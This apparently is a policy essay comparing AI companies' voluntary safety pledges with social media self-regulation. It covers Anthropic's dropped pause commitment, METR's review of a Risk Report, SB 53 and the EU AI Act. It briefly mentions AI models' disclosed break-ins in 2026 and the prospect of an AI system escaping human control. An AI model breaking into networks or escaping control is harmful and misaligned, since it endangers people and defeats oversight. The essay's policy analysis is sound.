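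In July 2023, OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI missed its target, which allowed four years and didn't depend on a single team, but outsiders had no figures to check whether the company was meeting it.

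### Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic committed to adopting stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

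Anthropic has itself reported some small early breaches. In October 2024 it said that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In May 2025 it weakened its next security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual skill or access. It made this change the same month it began applying the stricter safeguards to models.

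Anthropic made a much larger change on February 24, 2026, when it dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness first, and that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards stronger models would need, including security against the most capable state hackers. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead.

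The new version of Anthropic's safety policy keeps the existing safeguards but turns many of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also adds Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger its models pose and explains its decisions to go ahead. A separate roadmap lists safety goals that the company calls public but nonbinding. By April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them.

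Williams and Freund carefully set out the arguments on both sides in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. Their first reaction was negative. They worried that without the pause commitment, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

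But Williams and Freund also point out that the old commitment had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they came to prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still fault Anthropic for letting people believe the commitment was firmer than it was.

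Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise from an AI company worthless.

Anthropic withdrew this promise before the situation it covered had arisen, which is different from releasing a model in defiance of a rule still in force. Even so, a company that can withdraw a safety promise when keeping it becomes a disadvantage has not given outsiders much to rely on. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, under which Anthropic had agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Critics had predicted that competition would defeat voluntary pledges, and Anthropic named competition as a main reason for the change. Its explanation also supports the view that it did not act in bad faith, since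 a company may sincerely want a rule that it is unwilling to follow alone.

Still, Anthropic says that the policy had led it to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. This is the company's own account, but it describes how behavior changed after a commitment, which the White House scores do not. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later drew on such frameworks when they wrote binding rules.

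Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Some revisions tightened it. In April, for example, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard its public mission, the power to request outside review of a Risk Report.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their danger thresholds. Some made pausing depend on what competitors did. Between 2024 and 2026, the four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models.

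### Restraint and outside review

NPR reported that OpenAI halted a rollout over safety concerns just before the 2026 Accord was signed. The halt is one sign of restraint, but a single case doesn't show how long a delay the company would accept or whether it would give up a model altogether.

Anthropic's Risk Reports provide another test, because the company let an outside group, METR, review part of the first one with access to some non-public material. That report, from February 2026, argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

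Anthropic published another report in August. It was 186 pages long and covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026).

Anthropic published the reports it had promised and gave METR material for a review that its policy did not yet require. But METR's verdict on the February report shows that a company can keep a promise to publish its reasoning even when that reasoning is unsound. A study that checked only whether Anthropic had published a Risk Report would have found that it fully complied.

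The Future of Life Institute also tries to judge substance in its index. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- in planning for existential risks from AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the previous edition was also harsh, with few grades above a C.

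These grades measure safety against the reviewers' standards, not the share of promises companies kept. DeepSeek, for example, signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share that concern. Four of the nine companies, including all three that failed, did not answer its survey. Mistral objected that the method penalizes developers who release their model weights and let customers add their own safeguards. The finding that four leading companies had weakened their pause pledges depends less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

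The index used evidence only up to June 3, 2026, almost four months before the 2026 Accord was signed. It is still too early to fully assess compliance with the Accord, because the first dates the signatories agreed with the White House task force fall on December 31.

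## Whether the two cases are alike

Until the Accord's first deadlines pass, predictions about whether its signatories will comply have to rest partly on precedent. The platforms' record is useful only if AI companies share the traits that made the platforms fall short. Defenders of voluntary commitments say the two cases differ in how the companies make money, what outsiders can check and who is making the promises.

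### Incentives

Social media companies promised to restrain something that earned them money. The business professors Michael Cusumano, David Yoffie and Annabelle Gawer argue in The Regulatory Review's *Pushing Social Media Platforms to Self-Regulate* (2022) that platforms often speed the spread of extreme content because it keeps users engaged, which brings in billions of dollars from advertisers. AI companies have relied more on selling subscriptions and access to their models. A hospital or bank that pays for a model doesn't want it to leak records or invent facts, so the company selling it has a commercial reason to keep some of its safety promises.

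But customers care about only some of what AI companies have promised. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon or break into a network, most of the victims will be people who aren't the company's customers. Customers also can't see how well a company guards its model weights. On promises like these, an AI company's incentives look more like a social media platform's.

Competition weakens the incentives further. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (February 2025), the forecaster and AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Every company benefits from public trust if they all take care, but one that cuts corners can release sooner and spend less, which puts pressure on the others to follow. A year later, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pause commitment.

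Some AI companies are also adopting the platforms' business model. Belli notes that OpenAI already shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users, and he worries that companies learn more about people from chatbots than they ever did from social media. A platform has to infer from someone's clicks that they own a dog, whereas chatbot users state their preferences and may reveal medical problems or secrets. Advertising gives a company a reason to use that information and to keep people talking. This incentive matters much more for promises about privacy and users' well-being than for promises about biological weapons, since refusing to help with those costs little advertising revenue.

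### Verification

Government testers can examine an AI model before the public uses it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Britain's institute has also tested models before release. Nobody could have tested a social network this way, because its harms depend on what millions of people post and how others react.

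Such access often depends on the company's consent, however, as academic access to platform data did before companies withdrew it. A test before release also mostly measures what a model can do, not whether the company secures its weights or what happens once people start confiding in the model. Chatbot use is harder to study than platform use. As Belli explains, researchers can collect public posts to see what a social media algorithm promotes, but only the user and the company can see a chat. Outside auditors may have to ask users to donate their conversations, which is slow and may attract an unrepresentative group.

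*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more pessimistic. It describes self-reporting as the only accountability mechanism in the voluntary commitments it examines, including the White House and Seoul commitments. That is a fair reading of the texts, but it overstates the problem in practice, since government institutes and METR have done some outside checking. Its other objection, which is harder to answer, is that companies can revise their commitments alone and nothing in a voluntary pledge lets an outsider make a company delay or withdraw a model, even after a bad test result.

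### Actors

Only a few companies build the most capable models, so they should find it easier to agree on rules and notice when one of them breaks those rules. Some of their leaders also ask for regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation by July 2026. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the US government's role.

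Social media executives asked for rules too. In 2020 the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter agreed that Congress should modify Section 230, the 1996 law that shields American platforms from most liability for users' posts. *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, 2021) interprets this as the executives preferring to shape a change they could see coming. A request for regulation is therefore weak evidence that a company will restrain itself. Support for a specific bill that goes against the company's interests is better evidence.

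Some of the companies are also the same. Google and Meta signed both the EU's platform codes and the American AI pledges, and Khanna alleges that Mark Zuckerberg drafted the 2026 Accord. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the bloc's AI Act. The New World's *Trump goes all in on AI* presents the refusal as part of Silicon Valley's preference for self-regulation over outside rules. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

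Meta's record is a good reason to distrust Meta's promises, but a weaker reason to distrust those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no part in the platform codes. Google signed the AI code that Meta rejected. Refusing to sign doesn't break a promise, and it may be more honest than signing without meaning to comply.

### Harm

Legislators usually write safety laws after something has gone wrong. Wildeford gives the example of a 1911 dam collapse in Pennsylvania that killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. The DSA also followed years of visible trouble on the platforms. But if an AI system caused harm on a global scale, or escaped human control, there might be no chance to learn from the failure. This difference makes the critics' warning more serious. It makes a broken promise more harmful, though no more likely, and it makes a pledge that is merely too weak much more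 dangerous.

Not every AI failure would be of this kind. The break-ins by AI models that companies disclosed in 2026 did limited damage, and governments could learn from them, but the response in Washington was another voluntary pledge.

The severity of the possible harm also creates a problem for supporters of early legislation, who want binding rules before the first disaster, when lawmakers know least about which rules work. Wildeford warns that overly strict rules can block valuable innovation. His example is the US environmental review law, which he says has stalled clean energy and infrastructure projects for years. He accepts this risk for AI to some extent because he thinks the technology may be moving too fast for the usual slow move from voluntary practice to regulation.

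### From pledge to law

A central argument for voluntary commitments is that they usually lead to law, though critics say they delay it. In Wildeford's account, companies try out a practice, others copy it, and governments make it compulsory once it has proved workable. He cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through industry associations before regulators wrote them into law.

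The promise to publish a safety framework is a good test because it has gone through these stages. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). At the AI Seoul Summit, more companies promised to publish their own. Their commitments, reproduced in full in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, also let them change their approach as the science developed if they publicly explained the changes.

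Lawmakers in California and the EU then took up the idea. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The EU AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Under its code of practice, they do this through a written framework that they submit to the EU's AI Office.

| Instrument | Timing | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
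|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Agreed May 2024; deadline February 2025 | Publish a safety framework | None |
| EU AI Act | In force August 1, 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2, 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Became law September 29, 2025; in effect from January 1, 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |

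California's SB 53 resembles a remedy that Cusumano, Yoffie and Gawer proposed for social media in The Regulatory Review. They wanted Congress to require platforms to obey their own terms of service and to let a federal agency enforce them. SB 53 turns an AI company's own safety policy into a legal duty. But a $1 million fine is small for the companies covered by the framework rule, which all have annual revenue above $500 million. They can also rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a pause commitment, as Anthropic did, without breaking this part of the law.

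In November 2026 Belli criticized both laws for relying mainly on self-assessment. In his description, the company runs the tests, chooses the method, decides what counts as harmful behavior and publishes its framework without needing outside confirmation. He contrasts this with EU food law, which defines what is safe and has national authorities take samples to check. His description fits SB 53 well. It fits the EU less well, because the code of practice calls for independent evaluators in many cases and the Commission can now evaluate models itself, although companies still set many of their own risk thresholds. Legislators have added penalties to the earlier voluntary commitments but have done less about verification.

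A better law might also have come sooner without the pledges. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. SB 53 does not require them. The sponsor of SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener, called it a chance to apply "hard lessons learned over the last decade" from the unchecked growth of new technology (quoted in Rinehart, 2024, *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and signed Wiener's SB 53 exactly a year later.

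Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, not that the companies' pledges made it unnecessary. So the veto doesn't show that voluntary commitments delayed the law. They may have influenced its content, though, since a bill that mostly codifies what leading companies already do will meet less resistance than one that demands more. If so, the danger is that when companies pledge little, the law won't require much more.

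The delay argument has little support in Europe. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the White House commitments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the planned duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, but the final Act kept binding duties.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued after the AI Seoul Summit that company frameworks were useful but no longer deserved most of the safety movement's political energy, because companies could break them without serious repercussions. One reader objected that breaking a public promise makes a company look untrustworthy to its own employees and to regulators, and can expose it to claims that it misled customers or shareholders.

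Soon after the first White House signing, Morar and Trivedi (2023) warned in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* that toothless self-regulation would anger Congress and might provoke an ill-conceived law. A failed pledge could then speed up legislation but leave the public worse off.

### Those who draw a different lesson

Some writers reject the lesson critics draw from social media. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the feeling that "we didn't regulate quick enough", which he believes drives the politics of AI. He praises the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce, under which the private sector would lead and governments would encourage self-regulation where possible. He thinks American internet companies flourished because the government limited itself to tasks such as preventing fraud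 and protecting competition. For new technology, he favors "minimally viable regulation", meaning a few simple rules that lawmakers adjust as they see the results.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *Challenging the Social Media Moral Panic* argues that Section 230 worked so well that platforms became big enough for people to hold them responsible for whatever their users see. Samples (2019), also writing for Cato, adds that American law and culture tightly limit the government's power to regulate speech.

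These arguments mostly concern whether light regulation did more good than harm. An industry can grow quickly while breaking its promises, so Rinehart's evidence of growth doesn't show that the platforms kept theirs. Samples's point may help the critics, because the two cases differ on free speech. In the United States, free-speech law would have blocked many rules on social media posts whether or not companies made pledges. Rules on securing model weights or testing for dangerous abilities face fewer such obstacles, so AI pledges could delay more legislation than social media pledges could. Companies could still use free-speech law to challenge requirements to publish statements.

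Writing for Cato, Juan Londoño (2026) defends the 2026 Accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He says it charts a path toward a self-regulatory standard for the most advanced AI and is in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions about governing such systems unanswered. His position is compatible with some of the critics' complaints, since a pledge can improve on what came before and still be too weak.

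BBB National Programs, which has an interest in self-regulation because it runs such schemes for industry, welcomed the 2023 commitments in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It called self-regulation a viable solution for a young and fast-changing field, and argued that the commitments are less voluntary than they look because the FTC and state authorities can enforce them under the rules on deceptive business practices. Wildeford makes a similar point about negligence suits, in which courts often judge a company by what others in its industry normally do. A widely adopted voluntary practice can become a legal standard this way without a new statute. But the FTC had the same power over Facebook, so that power doesn't distinguish AI companies from the platforms.

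### When self-regulation has worked

Older industries offer precedents too. Cusumano and colleagues examined several and concluded that companies regulate themselves seriously when the cost to them is manageable and the government credibly threatens to step in.

Video games met both conditions. After a 1993 Senate hearing on violent games, Senator Joseph Lieberman threatened to create a government ratings commission unless the industry acted. Game companies set up their own ratings board, which can fine a publisher up to $1 million for submitting misleading material. In 2009 the FTC judged that the game industry had the strongest code of the three entertainment industries it had investigated. Ratings cost the companies little, since they could keep selling violent games with a label on them.

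Cigarette advertising was a harder case because restraint threatened sales. In the 1960s the tobacco companies adopted voluntary limits, but the average teenager still saw more than 100 cigarette advertisements a month. The industry offered to stop advertising on radio and television only when regulators were considering a ban, and Congress banned the broadcast advertisements anyway. Cusumano and colleagues count this as evidence that a strong threat of regulation works. It is at least as good an argument for legislation, which ended the broadcast advertisements in 1971.

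One useful comparison for AI is between the nuclear power and chemical industries, which both began to police themselves after disasters, at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Bhopal in 1984. The nuclear operators' institute gained a reputation for improving safety, but studies found that the chemical companies' program mostly failed to produce substantial environmental improvements. Researchers attribute the difference partly to the nuclear industry's smaller size and more uniform business model. Nuclear operators also faced a powerful regulator.

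Frontier AI is a concentrated industry, like nuclear power, but its companies compete much more intensely. American nuclear operators at the time were mostly regional monopolies and had little to gain from beating one another to market. The AI companies' business models also vary, since some release their model weights for anyone to download and others keep them secret.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are trying to build something like the nuclear operators' institute. OpenAI confirmed the effort in September 2026, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The labs first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Their model is FINRA, the private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. But FINRA, too, has government backing. Federal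 law requires most brokers to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. An AI body without such backing could expel a company but couldn't stop it from releasing models.

The threat of federal action in the United States currently looks weak. Duball concluded after the Accord that the country would stick to self-regulation for major AI developers. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the companies would "be policing each other". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

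The states pose a more credible threat of regulation, but Congress could remove it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a blueprint from a leading AI developer that would write state measures such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. The blueprint appeared in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives. Such a law would make existing promises binding nationwide but end the pressure from states that might go further.

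In the EU, AI companies already have binding duties, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August. More rules are possible. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI in September 2026. How much this worries the companies will depend on enforcement, and the Commission took three years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act.

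The two conditions also help explain the AI companies' record so far. Companies have generally kept easy promises, such as describing what their models can do, but several have weakened their most demanding one, to pause. Cusumano and colleagues caution that their sample is small and exploratory, and that they chose cases for their likely lessons rather than at random. They also treat the movie industry as a success. Its self-regulation has lasted for decades, but its standards have slipped, as studios have put more and more violence into films rated PG-13, the industry's most profitable category.

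### The trouble with a single precedent

Forecasts about voluntary AI commitments depend largely on the choice of precedent. Someone who starts from tobacco or chemicals will expect AI pledges to fail, while someone who starts from video games or nuclear power will be more hopeful. Social media is a better precedent than most because it is recent and involves some of the same companies. But that overlap also makes it less independent as evidence, since some of its lessons may apply only to Meta or Google.

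Vague wording, weak verification, missing penalties and commercial pressure often occurred together, so we can't tell from the platforms' failures alone which of these four features mattered most. Comparisons within the platforms' record are more informative. YouTube and Twitter responded very differently to the same threat of a law in Germany, which suggests that pressure without a penalty works on some companies but not others.

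Finally, people in the AI debate know what happened with social media and are acting on it. Wiener drew on that history in defending SB 1047, and Griffin used it to demand outside checks on the White House commitments. If such warnings lead governments to add audits and penalties, AI companies may keep promises they would otherwise have broken, which would make the critics' prediction wrong.
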